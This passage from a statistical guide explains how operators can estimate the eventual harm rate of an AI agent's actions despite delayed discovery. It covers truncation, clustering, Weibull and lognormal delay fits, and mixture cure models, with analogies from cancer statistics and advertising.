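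Another useful column gives the source of the signal. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of production incidents. If an operator later adds a monitor or an audit, they can use this column to see which delays the change has shortened.

### The cut-off

The cut-off needs a date, a time and a time zone. Rahman and colleagues set theirs at 23:59:59 UTC on 31 December 2025. An operator should also save a copy of the harm register at the cut-off, because people keep adding cases and backdating them.

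Action E stays censored even though its harm was known by 4 July. An analyst who counts it as harmful searches four extra days for harms but doesn't add those days to the actions' ages, so the estimate is too high.

Some analysts also drop actions with short follow-up, which changes the mix of actions as well as the length of observation. Rahman and colleagues separated the two effects for Devin, an agent that takes on whole programming tasks. The hazard ratio against human code was 0.90 with all of Devin's code. It rose to 1.70 when they required at least eight months of follow-up, which removed 142 of Devin's 412 pull requests and 61.7 percent of its lines. When they kept the reduced set but cut its follow-up to 150 days, the ratio was 1.72, so the change came from which code was left, and the longer observation made almost no difference.

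Much of it came from a single pull request of 36,537 lines, which held 41.7 percent of Devin's code and had few later changes. Removing that pull request raised the ratio to 1.42. All of these estimates are imprecise, and the 95 percent interval around 1.70 runs from 1.00 to 2.90. An operator's rule requiring 60 days of follow-up might remove every action by the newest version of the agent, or all the work for the largest new customer. Computing the rate for the same reduced set at both lengths of follow-up shows whether a change in the rate comes from the longer follow-up or from the removal of those actions.

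### Matching a harm to an action

A harm report usually names a customer, a file or an account, and the analyst has to find the action that caused the harm. Ezell and colleagues say developers should log timestamps, anonymised user and session identifiers, the model version, and each use of a tool, including the tool's state before and after. For action A, the before-and-after state would show that the folder was private until the agent changed it. Without a record of that state, the log might show only that the agent had opened the folder's settings.

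Matching harms to agent actions by location is unreliable. Rahman and colleagues compared a position method, which followed each line of code by its place in the file, with an identity method, which followed the line itself through moves and renames. On the same sample, the position method found changes to 64.5 percent of human-written lines and the identity method found changes to 29.0 percent. Rahman then read the history of 300 lines without seeing either method's results. Only 35.9 percent of the changes from the position method were real, compared with 98.7 percent from the identity method. An analyst who attributes every fault in a file to the agent that once edited it will make the same kind of mistake. A second person can check the matching by tracing a random sample of harms from scratch.

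The operator also needs a rule for attributing harms that follow from several actions. Suppose the agent enters a wrong price in a list and then emails that price to 3,000 customers. Attributing each harm to the last action before it gives 3,000 harmful actions, while attributing it to the action that introduced the error gives one. Sidhu and colleagues consider it an open problem whether repeated failures are one incident or many.

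### One cause, many harmful actions

A rate can depend heavily on the unit counted. In a made-up example by Rahman and colleagues, one pull request adds 10,000 lines, which someone reformats a week later, and 99 others add 10 lines each, which nobody touches. The share of code changed is 91 percent if counted by line and 1 percent if counted by pull request. Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. An operator who wants p, the share of actions that eventually cause harm, should count actions but group them by task, customer or incident when calculating the uncertainty, because harms with a common cause occur together.

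Take the 559 harmful actions that the constructed example has by day 90. If they were independent, the standard error of the count would be √559, about 24. Now suppose that they came from 40 root causes, which produced n₁, n₂ and so on up to n₄₀ harmful actions. If the causes arise independently of one another, the standard error is approximately

**√(n₁² + n₂² + … + n₄₀²)**

With 40 causes of equal size, about 14 harmful actions each, the standard error of the harm count is 88, and the 95 percent interval for the 90-day harm rate widens from 0.51–0.61 percent to 0.39–0.73 percent. If one cause produced 250 of the harmful actions and the other 39 shared the rest equally, the standard error would be 255, and the 559 harms would estimate the rate about as precisely as five independent ones.

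The same applies to the delays. When somebody notices the wrong price, all 3,000 emails become known harms on the same day. The 559 delays therefore contain at most about 40 separate observations of how long discovery takes.

Operators know root causes only for harms, but the calculation requires groups that include harmless actions too, so tasks or customers are practical groups. The analyst draws whole groups at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original data, and then recalculates the rate. After several hundred repetitions, the middle 95 percent of the results form the interval. Each group must be broad enough to contain all the actions that share a cause. If many customers share one faulty instruction template, grouping by customer still makes the interval too narrow.

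Rahman and colleagues measured how much the grouping matters. They ran their comparison of agent and human code in 88 specifications, which differed in how they tracked lines, which files they kept, what they used as the unit, what they counted as a change, and whether they compared code across repositories or within them. For Devin, 22 specifications made the comparison across repositories:

| Treated as independent | Devin's code modified later | No significant difference | Devin's code modified sooner |
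|---|---|---|---|
| Individual units, mostly lines | 5 | 2 | 15 |
| Pull requests | 0 | 13 | 9 |
| Repositories | 1 | 18 | 3 |

The 22 estimates are the same in every row, and only their intervals differ. In the basic line-by-line comparison, treating the lines as independent made the interval about 50 times too narrow. Rahman and colleagues tested whether even the last three "sooner" results could be due to chance by shuffling the labels that marked which pull requests came from Devin and repeating the analysis 500 times. About a third of the shuffles produced at least three "sooner" results.

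Even with errors clustered by repository, code from the other agents, mostly GitHub Copilot, still lasted longer than human code in 13 of 22 cross-repository specifications, more than shuffling would explain. The outcome here was any change to a line. Harms may cluster more or less strongly than edits do, and an operator has to do the calculation to find out which. Having few groups also limits what a comparison can detect. Only 31 repositories contained both Devin's code and human code, and a comparison within them could have detected only a roughly threefold difference. An agent with 30 customers has a similar problem, even if it executes millions of actions.

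### Faults and their signs

**Harms still under investigation.** Investigators may confirm a harm before they know which action caused it. The case then has a discovery date but no execution date, so it drops out of the table and the projection comes out too low. A group of mostly recent harm reports without an action identifier is a sign of this problem. A lengthening gap between first signals and confirmations suggests a related problem, a backlog that is slowing discovery. The operator should report the number of open cases next to the number of confirmed ones, and repeat the projection with a plausible share of the open cases included.

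**Deleted logs.** In 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. Some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements under which the developer stored nothing by default. If the operator in the constructed example relied on a 30-day log, it could trace the 315 harms that people discover within 30 days but none of the other 685. The measured harm rate would level off at 0.32 percent and look final. An operator can recognize this problem when the longest traced delay equals the retention period and untraceable harms keep accumulating.

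Keeping flagged records for longer than the rest can make matters worse, because after 30 days the harmful actions remain and the harmless ones are gone, which leaves the log truncated like an incident register. A daily count of executed actions prevents this, since the projection needs only the ages of harmless actions. Tracing requires more detail about every action, including at least its time, task, tool and the object that the agent changed. Even this short record can be sensitive, and Sidhu and colleagues warn that attackers can sometimes re-identify people in data that a company has pseudonymised.

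**Reversed actions.** A reversal appears in the records as a second change that restores an object's earlier state. If a colleague closes folder A again within a minute, before anyone has opened it, the action can no longer cause harm. The agent still executed it, so it belongs in the denominator of p, and its age runs to the cut-off. If its follow-up ends at the reversal instead, standard survival methods assume that it would have gone on to cause harm as often as the actions that nobody reversed, and the estimate is too high. If the harm could have happened before the reversal, the action needs the same follow-up as any other, because closing the folder does not recover files that someone has already downloaded.

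Signs that an analyst chose the cut-off after looking at the data are an odd date, often just before a batch of discoveries, and a projection that jumps when the date moves by a week. Rahman and colleagues chose a time window after seeing their curves. In that window, the first week after merging, Devin's code changed sooner than human code in the same repositories (hazard ratio 1.72, p = 0.007). They then chose an early window using a random half of the repositories and tested it on the other half. The effect did not reappear in any of five such splits. Fixed cut-offs, such as the last day of every month, take the choice away from the analyst.

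## Fitting a Weibull or lognormal delay

The operator has a delay for every harm found by the cut-off, but none for the harms still hidden. To estimate how many are hidden, an analyst usually assumes that all the delays follow one family of curves, such as the Weibull or lognormal. They pick the curve that best fits the observed delays, then use it to estimate the share of delays too long to have been seen yet. The fitted curve, F(t), covers only the actions that eventually prove harmful, so the share of actions that never do needs a separate estimate.

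*Extrapolation beyond the end of trials to estimate long term survival* (Latimer and Adler, 2022) lists six families of distributions that health economists routinely try. The Weibull and the lognormal are the two most common for lifetimes, according to *Prediction of remaining life of power transformers* (2009). Both have two parameters, and they differ mainly in how the discovery hazard rises or falls over time.

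### The Weibull distribution

The Weibull delay distribution is

**F(t) = 1 − exp(−(t/λ)^k)**

The scale λ is a length of time. Whatever the value of k, people have discovered 63 percent of the eventual harms by age λ. The shape k determines how the hazard changes with age. In general the hazard is f(t)/(1 − F(t)), where the density f(t) is the rate at which F rises and 1 − F(t) is the share still hidden. For the Weibull this works out to

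**h(t) = (k/λ) × (t/λ)^(k−1)**

The running constructed example has k = 0.7 and λ = 120 days. To find the share discovered by day 30, divide 30 by 120 to get 0.25 and raise it to the power 0.7 to get 0.379. Then exp(−0.379) is 0.685, the share still hidden, so people have found 31.5 percent. The same steps give the other ages:

| Age t | (t/120)^0.7 | F(t) | Found, of 1,000 | Hazard per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
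| 10 days | 0.176 | 16.1% | 161 | 1.23% |
| 30 days | 0.379 | 31.5% | 315 | 0.88% |
| 60 days | 0.616 | 46.0% | 460 | 0.72% |
| 90 days | 0.818 | 55.9% | 559 | 0.64% |

On day 10, 839 harms remain hidden and people find about 10 a day. By day 90, 441 remain and people find about 3 a day.

When k = 1, the Weibull becomes the exponential distribution, F(t) = 1 − exp(−t/λ), with a constant hazard of 1/λ. Delays follow this distribution when the chance of discovery doesn't depend on how long the harm has been hidden. An auditor who checks a random 1 percent of all past actions every day would produce exponential delays with a mean of about 100 days. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (Lohn and Jackson, 2022) uses an exponential curve for the time computer systems take to install an available security patch, with half patched within about 100 days.

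When k is below 1, the hazard falls with age. One cause is that people pay more attention to recent events. Lohn and Jackson fitted a Weibull to the time developers took to write a patch after a vulnerability was disclosed, and got k = 0.57. They conclude that developers are more inclined to fix a new problem than a long-known one.

The hazard can also fall because some harms are easier to find than others. Suppose people discover half of an agent's harms at a rate of 5 percent a day and the other half at 0.5 percent a day. The overall hazard starts at 2.75 percent and falls to 1.4 percent by day 30 and 0.6 percent by day 90, because most of the easy harms have been found, even though no single harm has become harder to find. An operator who wants to speed up discovery needs to know which explanation is right, but can't tell from the delays alone. The bug fixes to agents' code came fastest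 in the first weeks after merging, which also suggests a k below 1.

When k is above 1, the hazard rises with age, as it does for parts that wear out. *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from the US standards institute NIST, gives the example of fuel pumps with k = 1.5 and λ = 8,000 hours of use. If the pumps run 800 hours a year, about 30 percent fail within five years. An agent's mistake can behave like this if its effects build up. If an agent changes a backup schedule so that it silently skips some files, the number of missing files grows every week, and so does the chance that somebody needs one of them.

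Recent Weibull analyses of how often agents complete tasks, such as the one Ord discusses in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), measure time by task length. Their k of about 0.6 therefore describes when agents fail during a task, not how long harms stay hidden.

### The lognormal distribution

A delay is lognormal if its logarithm follows the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. With μ and σ for the mean and standard deviation of the logarithm,

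**F(t) = Φ(z), where z = (ln t − μ)/σ**

and Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. Half of the discoveries come by age e^μ. The hazard is

**h(t) = φ(z) / (σ × t × (1 − Φ(z)))**

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at z. This hazard starts at zero, rises to a single peak and then falls. For example, take a median of 71 days, as in the running example, and σ = 1. The hazard is 0.6 percent a day on day 10, peaks at 1.2 percent on day 44, and is back down to 0.6 percent after a year.

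A larger σ makes the hazard peak earlier. With the same median, the peak comes on day 10 if σ is 1.5 and on day 1 or 2 if σ is 2. When σ is 2, the hazard therefore falls over almost the whole period an operator can observe, as it does for a Weibull with k below 1. According to Minitab's *Uses of the lognormal distribution to model reliability data*, the two families may fit the same data equally well, but their projections can differ greatly.

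Lognormal delays arise when many independent factors multiply. A harm might take twice as long to surface because few people use the file, and an overworked complaints team might triple that longer delay. The logarithm of the delay is the sum of the factors' logarithms, and a sum of many independent terms is roughly normal.

A hazard that rises and then falls can also come from two steps in sequence. In Lohn and Jackson's model, somebody has to write a patch before anyone can install it. The shortest delays are the most likely for each step alone, but the total delay is rarely very short because at least one step usually takes a while. The density of the total delay therefore rises to a peak and then declines. If the operator measures delays up to confirmation, harms from an agent go through similar steps, because somebody has to notice a sign of trouble and then investigate it. So a lognormal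 is worth trying even when most complaints arrive quickly.

### The likelihood when only discovered harms are on record

*Maximum likelihood* means choosing the parameter values that make the observed data most probable. To apply it to an incident register, an analyst needs the probability of each recorded delay, given that the harm entered the register.

Take an action of age a at the cut-off. The probability that it is in the register is p × F(a), where p is the eventual harm rate. The probability density for being there with a delay of exactly t is p × f(t). Dividing the second by the first gives what one recorded harm contributes to the likelihood:

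**f(t) / F(a), for any t up to a**

The likelihood of the whole register is the product of these terms. If an analyst forgets the truncation and multiplies only the f(t) terms, the fitted delays are too short.

A small constructed case shows by how much. All of an agent's actions have reached an age of 30 days, and people have found five harms, after 2, 5, 9, 17 and 27 days. Assume that the delays are exponential, so that the only unknown is their mean, m. Without the denominator, the best estimate of m is the plain average, 12 days. On that curve F(30) is 92 percent, which suggests that few harms remain. With the denominator, the best m solves

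**m − 30/(e^(30/m) − 1) = 12**

The left side is the expected delay among harms that people discover within 30 days. The solution is about 24 days, twice the plain average, and F(30) drops to 71 percent.

Leroy, Dauxois and colleagues (2014), in *Estimating time-to-onset of adverse drug reactions from spontaneous reporting databases*, tested both versions on simulated data. They drew delays from a known curve, kept only those short enough to be reported before the cut-off, and repeated this 1,000 times for each setting. In one setting, the shape was 0.5 and half the delays were longer than the observation window. Without the denominator, the estimated rate of onset (1/λ) averaged about 16 times the true value, and using 500 cases instead of 100 made almost no difference. With the denominator, it averaged 2.4 times the true value for 100 cases and 1.3 times for 500.

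They then applied both methods to 64 French patients who had developed lymphoma after treatment with anti-TNF drugs. The earliest treatment had begun 529 weeks before the cut-off.

| Family | Mean delay without the denominator | Mean delay with it (95% interval) | Share of delays under 529 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 135 weeks | 581 weeks (264 to 7,528) | 60% |
| Weibull | 135 weeks | 193 weeks (150 to 432) | 98% |
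| Log-logistic | 171 weeks | 567 weeks (207 to 1.8 trillion) | 76% |

The log-logistic distribution is related to the lognormal. The Weibull fitted the observed delays best, with a shape parameter of about 1.5, and Leroy and colleagues call it a reasonable candidate, but the correction lengthened the Weibull's mean delay by more than a year.

### Why the delays do not give the number still to come

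The harm rate p cancels out of the likelihood, so fitting the delay curve requires no count of actions, and an analyst who has a register but no log can still do it. For the same reason, the delays carry no information about p.

The height of the delay curve also cancels, because halving F at every age up to the longest one on record would halve f too and leave f/F unchanged. In the running example, in a register at age 90 days, 29 percent of the harms *found so far* came by day 10, 56 percent by day 30 and 82 percent by day 60. Those shares are equally compatible with an eventual total of 559 (no harms left to find), 1,000 or 5,000.

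Kalbfleisch and Lawless (1989) analysed this problem in data on AIDS. The data gave the dates of infection and diagnosis for patients thought to have caught HIV from blood transfusions, but left out infected people who had not yet developed AIDS. Without assuming a family of curves, some quantities were easy to estimate, but the total number infected and the percentiles of the time from infection to AIDS were difficult.

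Assuming a Weibull still leaves the estimate imprecise, even though k and λ fix the entire curve, including the part beyond the data. Suppose that the 559 constructed harms are independent, that every action is 90 days old, and that the delays really are Weibull. By standard large-sample theory, the register alone would then give k to within about 0.09, but the 95 percent interval for F(90) would run from 33 to 78 percent, or about 710 to 1,680 eventual harms.

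Such an interval also assumes that the distribution family is correct. An exponential curve fitted to the same 559 delays, with the correct denominators, has a mean of 45 days and projects about 650 harms. The earlier exponential calculation, which ignored truncation, projected about 590. Correcting the denominators therefore recovers little of the shortfall when the assumed shape is wrong.

Seaman, Presanis and Jackson (2021), in *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic*, show how wide the range can be. They fitted a gamma distribution (another standard family) and a lognormal, each in four ways, to data on 304 people in England who had died with COVID-19 by 5 April 2020, on average 7.1 days after their first symptoms. The estimated share of eventual deaths that would come more than 30 days after the first symptoms ranged from 21 to 88 percent, compared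 with 2 percent in the sample. Yet the gamma and lognormal curves looked much more alike over the first 31 days, where the data could test them.

Part of that range came from different assumptions about how fast the epidemic was growing. With a growth rate of 14 percent a day, taken from earlier work, the gamma curve had a mean of 36 days. When Seaman and colleagues estimated the growth rate from their own data, they got 11 percent a day and a mean of 19 days.

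An agent's operator can be better placed to estimate the delays, because the log shows how many actions the agent executed each day. Suppose the agent executes equally many actions on Monday and Tuesday, and that people discover every harm either on the same day or on the next. By Tuesday night, they have discovered 20 of Monday's harms, 10 on each day, and none of Tuesday's. From Monday's harms alone, an analyst would estimate that half of all harms surface on the same day. But then about 10 of Tuesday's harms should have surfaced too, so the true share is probably below half. Seaman and colleagues found that ignoring this kind of information can reduce precision as much as discarding 42 percent of the cases. However, the inference depends on p being the same on both days. If the operator installed a safer version of the agent on Monday night, an analyst would mistake the improvement for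 slower discovery.

### Steps of the fit

1. List the delay of every discovered harm and the age of its action at the cut-off. A delay longer than the age means that a date is wrong or that the discovery came after the cut-off.

2. Turn each delay into a range. If the agent sent an email at 15:00 on 20 May and somebody confirmed the harm at an unrecorded time on 22 May, the delay was between 33 and 57 hours. In the likelihood, F(57 hours) − F(33 hours) then replaces f(t). Charniga and colleagues advise against using the midpoint of the range instead, because it may bias the result. Ranges also prevent a breakdown: when k is below 1, the Weibull density is infinite at zero, so a single delay recorded as "0 days" would make the likelihood infinite.

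3. Add up ln(F(upper end) − F(lower end)) − ln F(age) over all harms, and let software find the parameters that make the sum as large as possible. Searching over ln k and ln λ keeps both parameters positive. The R package flexsurv, which Seaman and colleagues used, handles truncated data.

4. Start the search from several different points. All of them should lead to the same estimates.

5. Repeat the fit with the exponential and lognormal families, and keep the parameters of every fit, including the ones that did worse.

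6. Resample whole tasks or customers, as for the harm rate, and refit the curve each time to get an interval for F at each age of interest.

*Nowcasting the 2022 mpox outbreak in England* (2023) fitted a truncated Weibull to reporting delays and left out the uncertainty in the fitted curve, because the nowcasts were well calibrated without it. But a nowcast only estimates recent cases that have yet to be reported. Projecting an eventual harm rate from short follow-up depends on delays longer than any yet observed, where most of the uncertainty lies, so the operator should include the uncertainty in the fitted curve.

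The fitted parameters are also easy to misread. The Weibull λ is the scale, not the mean delay. In the running example, λ is 120 days and the mean is 152 days. Some authors use λ for the rate instead. Leroy and colleagues, for example, report a λ of 0.00468 per week, which is equivalent to a scale of 214 weeks. For the lognormal, μ is the mean of the logarithms, not the logarithm of the mean. A median of 71 days with σ = 1 gives a μ of 4.26 and a mean delay of 117 days.

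### Plots that check the fit

The most useful plot compares the fitted curve with an estimate that assumes no distribution family. To make that estimate, an analyst works backwards from the longest delays and, at each step, uses only actions old enough to have shown a delay of that length. Suppose the constructed agent executes a second batch of 100,000 actions 30 days after the first. When the first batch is 60 days old, the register contains 460 harms from it, 315 of which people found within 30 days, and another 315 from the second batch. Only the first batch is old enough to have shown a delay longer than 30 days, so the analyst calculates the share found within 30 days from that batch alone, which gives 315 out of 460, or 68 percent. Pooling the two batches would give 630 out of 775, or 81 percent, which is too high.

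This estimate covers only delays of up to 60 days, so the fitted curve to plot against it is F(t)/F(60). Plotting F(t) would make even a perfect fit look bad. Leroy and colleagues used a plot of this kind to choose the Weibull for the lymphoma cases. The estimate is unreliable at long delays if few harms come from old actions. Seaman and colleagues' earliest case went back 64 days, but they stopped their comparison at 31 days so that at least 20 people had been observable for the whole period.

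The *Weibull plot* shows ln(−ln(1 − F(t))) against ln t. If the delays are Weibull, the points lie on a straight line with slope k. If the register is truncated, the analyst must first multiply the estimated shares by the fitted value of F at the longest age. Without this correction, the running example's shares of 29, 56 and 82 percent give a line that bends upwards, with a slope of about 0.8 between days 10 and 30 and 1.1 between days 30 and 60. Truncation alone can therefore make a falling hazard appear to rise.

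Charniga and colleagues also recommend simulating the recording process. The analyst draws delays from the fitted curve, removes those longer than the action's age, rounds the rest to whole days and plots them next to the delays in the real register. Both sets have then been truncated and rounded in the same way, so any remaining difference comes from the curve or from chance.

### Signs of a failed fit

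Sometimes the search doesn't converge, and λ keeps growing. *An imputation-based approach for parameter estimation in the presence of ambiguous censoring* (2011) notes that a maximum-likelihood estimate for a truncated Weibull may not exist. In the exponential case, no finite mean fits best if every action has the same age and the average recorded delay is at least half that age. In the five-harm example, this would happen if each discovery had come three days later, which would raise the average from 12 to 15 days. Even with the original delays, an infinite mean fits almost as well as 24 days. Its log-likelihood is only 0.3 lower, and a 95 percent interval normally includes every mean whose log-likelihood is within 1.9 of the maximum.

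The Weibull has the same weakness. As λ grows, F(t)/F(a) approaches (t/a)^k, which doesn't depend on λ, so increasing an already large λ hardly changes the fit. In Leroy and colleagues' simulations with shape 0.5 and 100 cases, the search failed in 31 percent of runs when a quarter of all delays fell within the observation window, 17 percent when half did, and 1 percent when 80 percent did. With shape 2, failures were rare. An operator whose search fails can still report the harm rate by the longest age reached, but shouldn't report the λ at which the software stopped.

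Near-failures are easier to miss because the software still returns a number. Typical signs are different answers from different starting points, a very wide interval (such as the trillion-week one in the lymphoma table), and a projection that changes greatly when the analyst removes two or three of the longest delays.

Spikes in discoveries by calendar date, such as at the end of each month or on the day of an audit, are another warning. If people confirm harms throughout the month and a clerk enters them all on the last day, the solution is to give each delay a range as wide as the month. If an audit found all the harms in one day, the dates are correct, but a smooth curve will predict too many discoveries between audits and too few at the next one. Clumps at particular ages, such as 30 days after execution, suggest a routine like monthly invoicing.

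The most dangerous failure occurs when some kinds of harm are discovered quickly and others slowly, because the fit can look fine. In another constructed example, half of an agent's 1,000 eventual harms are misdirected emails, which people discover after 5 days on average. The other half are wrongly opened folders, which they discover after 200 days on average. Both kinds have exponential delays. When all the actions are 30 days old, the register contains 499 emails and 70 folders. A single Weibull, fitted with the correct denominators, gives an F(30) of about 98 percent and a projection of about 580 harms instead of 1,000. The error is barely visible in the plots because the register has about 30 discoveries between days 20 and 30, compared with about 24 under the fitted curve, and random variation in such a count is about 5.

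Seaman and colleagues give a similar warning about COVID-19 deaths, since a minority of patients might survive for a long time on ventilators. It is safer to sort harms by kind before fitting any curves, using what the operator knows about how each kind is discovered. *Regression Models for Right Truncated Data with Applications to AIDS Incubation Times* (Kalbfleisch and Lawless, 1991) provides tests for whether truncated delays differ between groups. If they do, each group needs its own curve, as in *Prediction of remaining life of power transformers*, which groups transformers in this way.

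Fitting a separate curve to each kind of harm does not always produce a projection for every kind. In the mixed example, 30 days are enough to fit the email delays, but the delays for the 70 folders are spread almost evenly over the month, so an average delay of 60 days would fit them nearly as well as one of 200. The operator then has a firm total for the emails but only a minimum for the folders.

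## Separating harmless actions from harms not yet discovered

An analyst cannot use the delays in an incident register alone to estimate how many harms are still hidden, because p cancels out of the delays' likelihood. Estimating p also requires the actions with no discovered harm, called *silent* actions here. The running constructed example has 99,441 silent actions when every action is 90 days old. People will later discover harms from 441 of them and never from the other 99,000, but at day 90 the two groups look the same in the log.

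Standard survival analysis can handle censored records, but it usually assumes that everyone would experience the event if followed for long enough, as Sy and Taylor (2000) point out in *Estimation in a Cox Proportional Hazards Cure Model*. This assumption is reasonable when the event is death from any cause. For an agent's log, it would mean that every action eventually proves harmful, including those with no harm recorded so far.

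An ordinary Weibull, which makes this assumption, fits the constructed counts well through day 90 but projects far too many harms after that. The best fit has a shape of about 0.58 and a scale of about 1,900 years. It gives 157, 296, 442 and 559 harms by days 10, 30, 60 and 90, compared with constructed counts of 161, 315, 460 and 559. It then projects about 1,250 harms by one year instead of 887, about 4,600 by ten years instead of 1,000, and eventually all 100,000.

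### The mixture cure model

A *mixture cure model* assumes that people will eventually discover harm from a share p of actions, after delays that follow the distribution F(t), and will never discover harm from the remaining 1 − p. The analyst estimates p and F(t) together by maximum likelihood.

An action whose harm was discovered after a delay t contributes p × f(t) to the likelihood, where p is the probability that an action is harmful and f(t) is the density of the discovery delay for harmful actions.

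A silent action of age a may be harmless, with probability 1 − p. It may also be a harm still to come, with probability p × (1 − F(a)). Adding the two gives

**(1 − p) + p(1 − F(a)) = 1 − p F(a)**

The likelihood of the whole log is the product of p f(t) for every discovered harm and 1 − p F(a) for every action with no harm discovered so far. Setting p to 1 gives the ordinary survival model.

Silent actions of the same age contribute the same factor to the likelihood, so the analyst needs only the number executed each day. In the constructed example, the 99,441 silent actions add a single term to the log-likelihood, 99,441 × ln(1 − p F(90)).

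For any given delay curve, the best p solves

**n/p = Σ F(a)/(1 − p F(a))**

where n is the number of discovered harms and the sum runs over the silent actions. When p is small, the denominators are close to 1 and the solution is close to n/ΣF, the estimate that divides the harms found by the summed visible shares. The mixture model therefore agrees with the simple correction when the delay curve is known. What it adds is a way to estimate the curve from the same log and to carry the uncertainty in the curve over into p.

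Actions with no recorded harm help to estimate the delay curve only if the actions differ in age. If every action is 90 days old, the number of harms depends only on p × F(90), and for any delay curve there is a p that fits that number exactly. The analyst would get the same result by fitting the curve to the register alone and then dividing the observed harm rate by F(90). If the ages differ, comparing older and younger cohorts also helps to estimate the curve, as in the earlier example of Monday's and Tuesday's actions.

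### The chance that a silent action is a harm still to come

Software often fits this model with the *expectation-maximisation algorithm*, which treats the unknown group of each silent action as a missing label. Given provisional values of p and F, the expectation step calculates the probability that a silent action of age a belongs to the harmful group:

**w = p(1 − F(a)) / (1 − p F(a))**

The maximisation step then re-estimates p and the delay curve, counting each silent action as a fraction w of a harm. Sy and Taylor describe this weight as a fractional allocation to the susceptible group. The two steps alternate until the estimates converge.

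For a 90-day-old action in the constructed example, p(1 − F) is 0.01 × 0.441, or 0.00441, and 1 − pF is 0.9944. The chance that it is a harm still to come is therefore about 0.44 percent. Multiplying by the 99,441 silent actions gives about 441 hidden harms, which together with the 559 discovered ones makes 1,000. The chance falls as an action ages without incident:

| Age of a silent action | Chance that people will still discover harm from it |
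|---|---|
| 0 days | 1.00% |
| 10 days | 0.84% |
| 30 days | 0.69% |
| 60 days | 0.54% |
| 90 days | 0.44% |
| 1 year | 0.11% |

If the delay curve is known and the analyst starts from the crude count of 559, successive rounds of the algorithm raise the projected total to 805, 914, 962 and 984. Each round closes about 56 percent of the remaining gap, which is the share of harms visible by day 90. With data from day 10, each round would close only about 16 percent, so software that stops once the estimate barely changes can stop too early and report too low a rate.

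Medical statisticians use the same calculation to estimate the probability that a surviving patient is cured. Maller, Resnick and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture cure model methodology in survival analysis*, give this probability as (1 − p)/(1 − p F(t)), which is 1 − w. They cite a study by Engels and colleagues of more than 10.5 million cancer cases, which used such probabilities to judge whether people with a history of cancer could reasonably receive an organ transplant. An operator could use w to choose which silent actions to inspect. The weight w excludes harms that would never be discovered without an inspection, so a careful inspection may find more harms than w predicts.

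### Origins in cancer statistics

Maller and colleagues trace the model to a 1949 paper by J. W. Boag. He noticed that the survival times of patients who died of cancer roughly followed a lognormal curve, but that many patients treated early were still alive and free of symptoms years later. He proposed that treatment had permanently cured a proportion of patients and that the others had lognormal survival times. He estimated the proportion cured and the lognormal curve together by maximum likelihood for 121 women with breast cancer.

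An exponential curve fitted those women's data slightly better, but Boag preferred the lognormal because it also described his data on other cancers. Joseph Berkson and Robert Gage published a version with exponential survival times in 1952. Thirty years later, Vernon Farewell let patients' characteristics affect both the chance of cure and the survival times, which he assumed followed a Weibull distribution.

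Maller and colleagues refitted Boag's data with a Weibull distribution and got a shape parameter of 0.88, which is compatible with an exponential distribution. They also estimated the cured share from the level at which deaths stopped accumulating, without assuming a family of curves. This estimate was 30 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 19 to 48 percent. Nearly all the deaths came within about 90 months, but one woman died after 120.6 months, when the curve had been flat for more than two years.

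### The 1975 test of early projections

A projection is easier to judge years later, when the outcome is known. In *A test of several parametric statistical models*, Mould and Boag (1975) tested projections this way, using data on some 3,000 women treated for cervical cancer between 1945 and 1962. They grouped the women by hospital, stage of disease and five-year treatment period, and hospital records gave at least ten years of follow-up for each group. They fitted each model using only the deaths that doctors would have known about one to four years after the treatment period ended, then projected survival at 7, 10 or 15 years and compared it with actual survival.

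The lognormal cure model gave the most consistent projections. It worked from three years after the end of the treatment period for stages I and II, and from two years for stage III, which is more advanced and in which deaths come sooner. The competing models often did nearly as well for stages II and III. In stage I, where the fewest patients die and deaths come later, some of them gave no usable answer. The skew exponential model had no solution for three of the seven stage I groups. The exponential model's rate had a standard error of more than half its value for three of the seven, so Mould and Boag considered its projections of little practical use even though they were mostly accurate.

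This is encouraging evidence for cure models, but the lognormal fit relied on information that a new agent's operator would lack. The model was unstable in groups of this size when all three of its parameters (the cured share, the middle of the delay curve and its spread) were left free. Mould and Boag therefore fixed the spread at a value between 0.35 and 0.40, chosen partly from the long-term records of the same patients. With long follow-up, changing the assumed spread usually moved the estimated 10-year survival by no more than 3 percentage points. The choice mattered more with only three or four years of follow-up, as it would for any short record of an agent's harms.

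Even the lognormal model's 15-year survival projections were always too high in one stage I group, because seven women died of the cancer between 12 and 20 years after treatment.

Pooling different kinds of patients also made survival times harder to fit. In 25 of 26 single-stage groups, a lognormal with its spread free to vary adequately fitted the survival times of those who died. When Mould and Boag pooled the three stages from the London hospitals for 1945 to 1959, none of the lognormal or exponential curves they tried fitted. An operator who pools misdirected emails with wrongly opened folders may also find that none of these curves fits.

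### The same model in advertising

Advertisers face the same problem when they estimate how many clicks will lead to a purchase, or *conversion*. Chapelle's *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (2014) notes that conversions can happen up to a month after the user sees the ad and adds a model of the delay to the usual model of the conversion rate.

Ktena, Myana and colleagues (2019), working on the same problem at Twitter, give the details in *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction*. A logistic regression on features of the ad and the user estimates the probability p that a click will ever convert. If a click will convert, its delay follows an exponential distribution with a rate r that also depends on those features. A click that converted after a delay d contributes p × r·e^(−rd) to the likelihood, and one that has not converted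 by age a contributes 1 − p + p·e^(−ra).

For an exponential delay, f(d) is r·e^(−rd) and F(a) is 1 − e^(−ra), so these terms are the same as p f(d) and 1 − p F(a) in a mixture cure model. *Display advertising* (2017) describes Chapelle's approach as a mixture model fitted by maximum likelihood. A click corresponds to an action, and a purchase corresponds to a discovered harm.

Real delays often aren't exponential, and purchases tend to follow a regular rhythm. Yoshikawa and Imai (2018), in *A Nonparametric Delayed Feedback Model for Conversion Rate Prediction*, kept Chapelle's hidden variable for whether a click will eventually convert but replaced the exponential delay. They modeled the hazard as a sum of bell-shaped bumps at evenly spaced ages, with heights that depend on the ad and the user, so it can rise and fall as often as needed to fit the data. On real advertising data, their model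 predicted conversions better than the exponential version.

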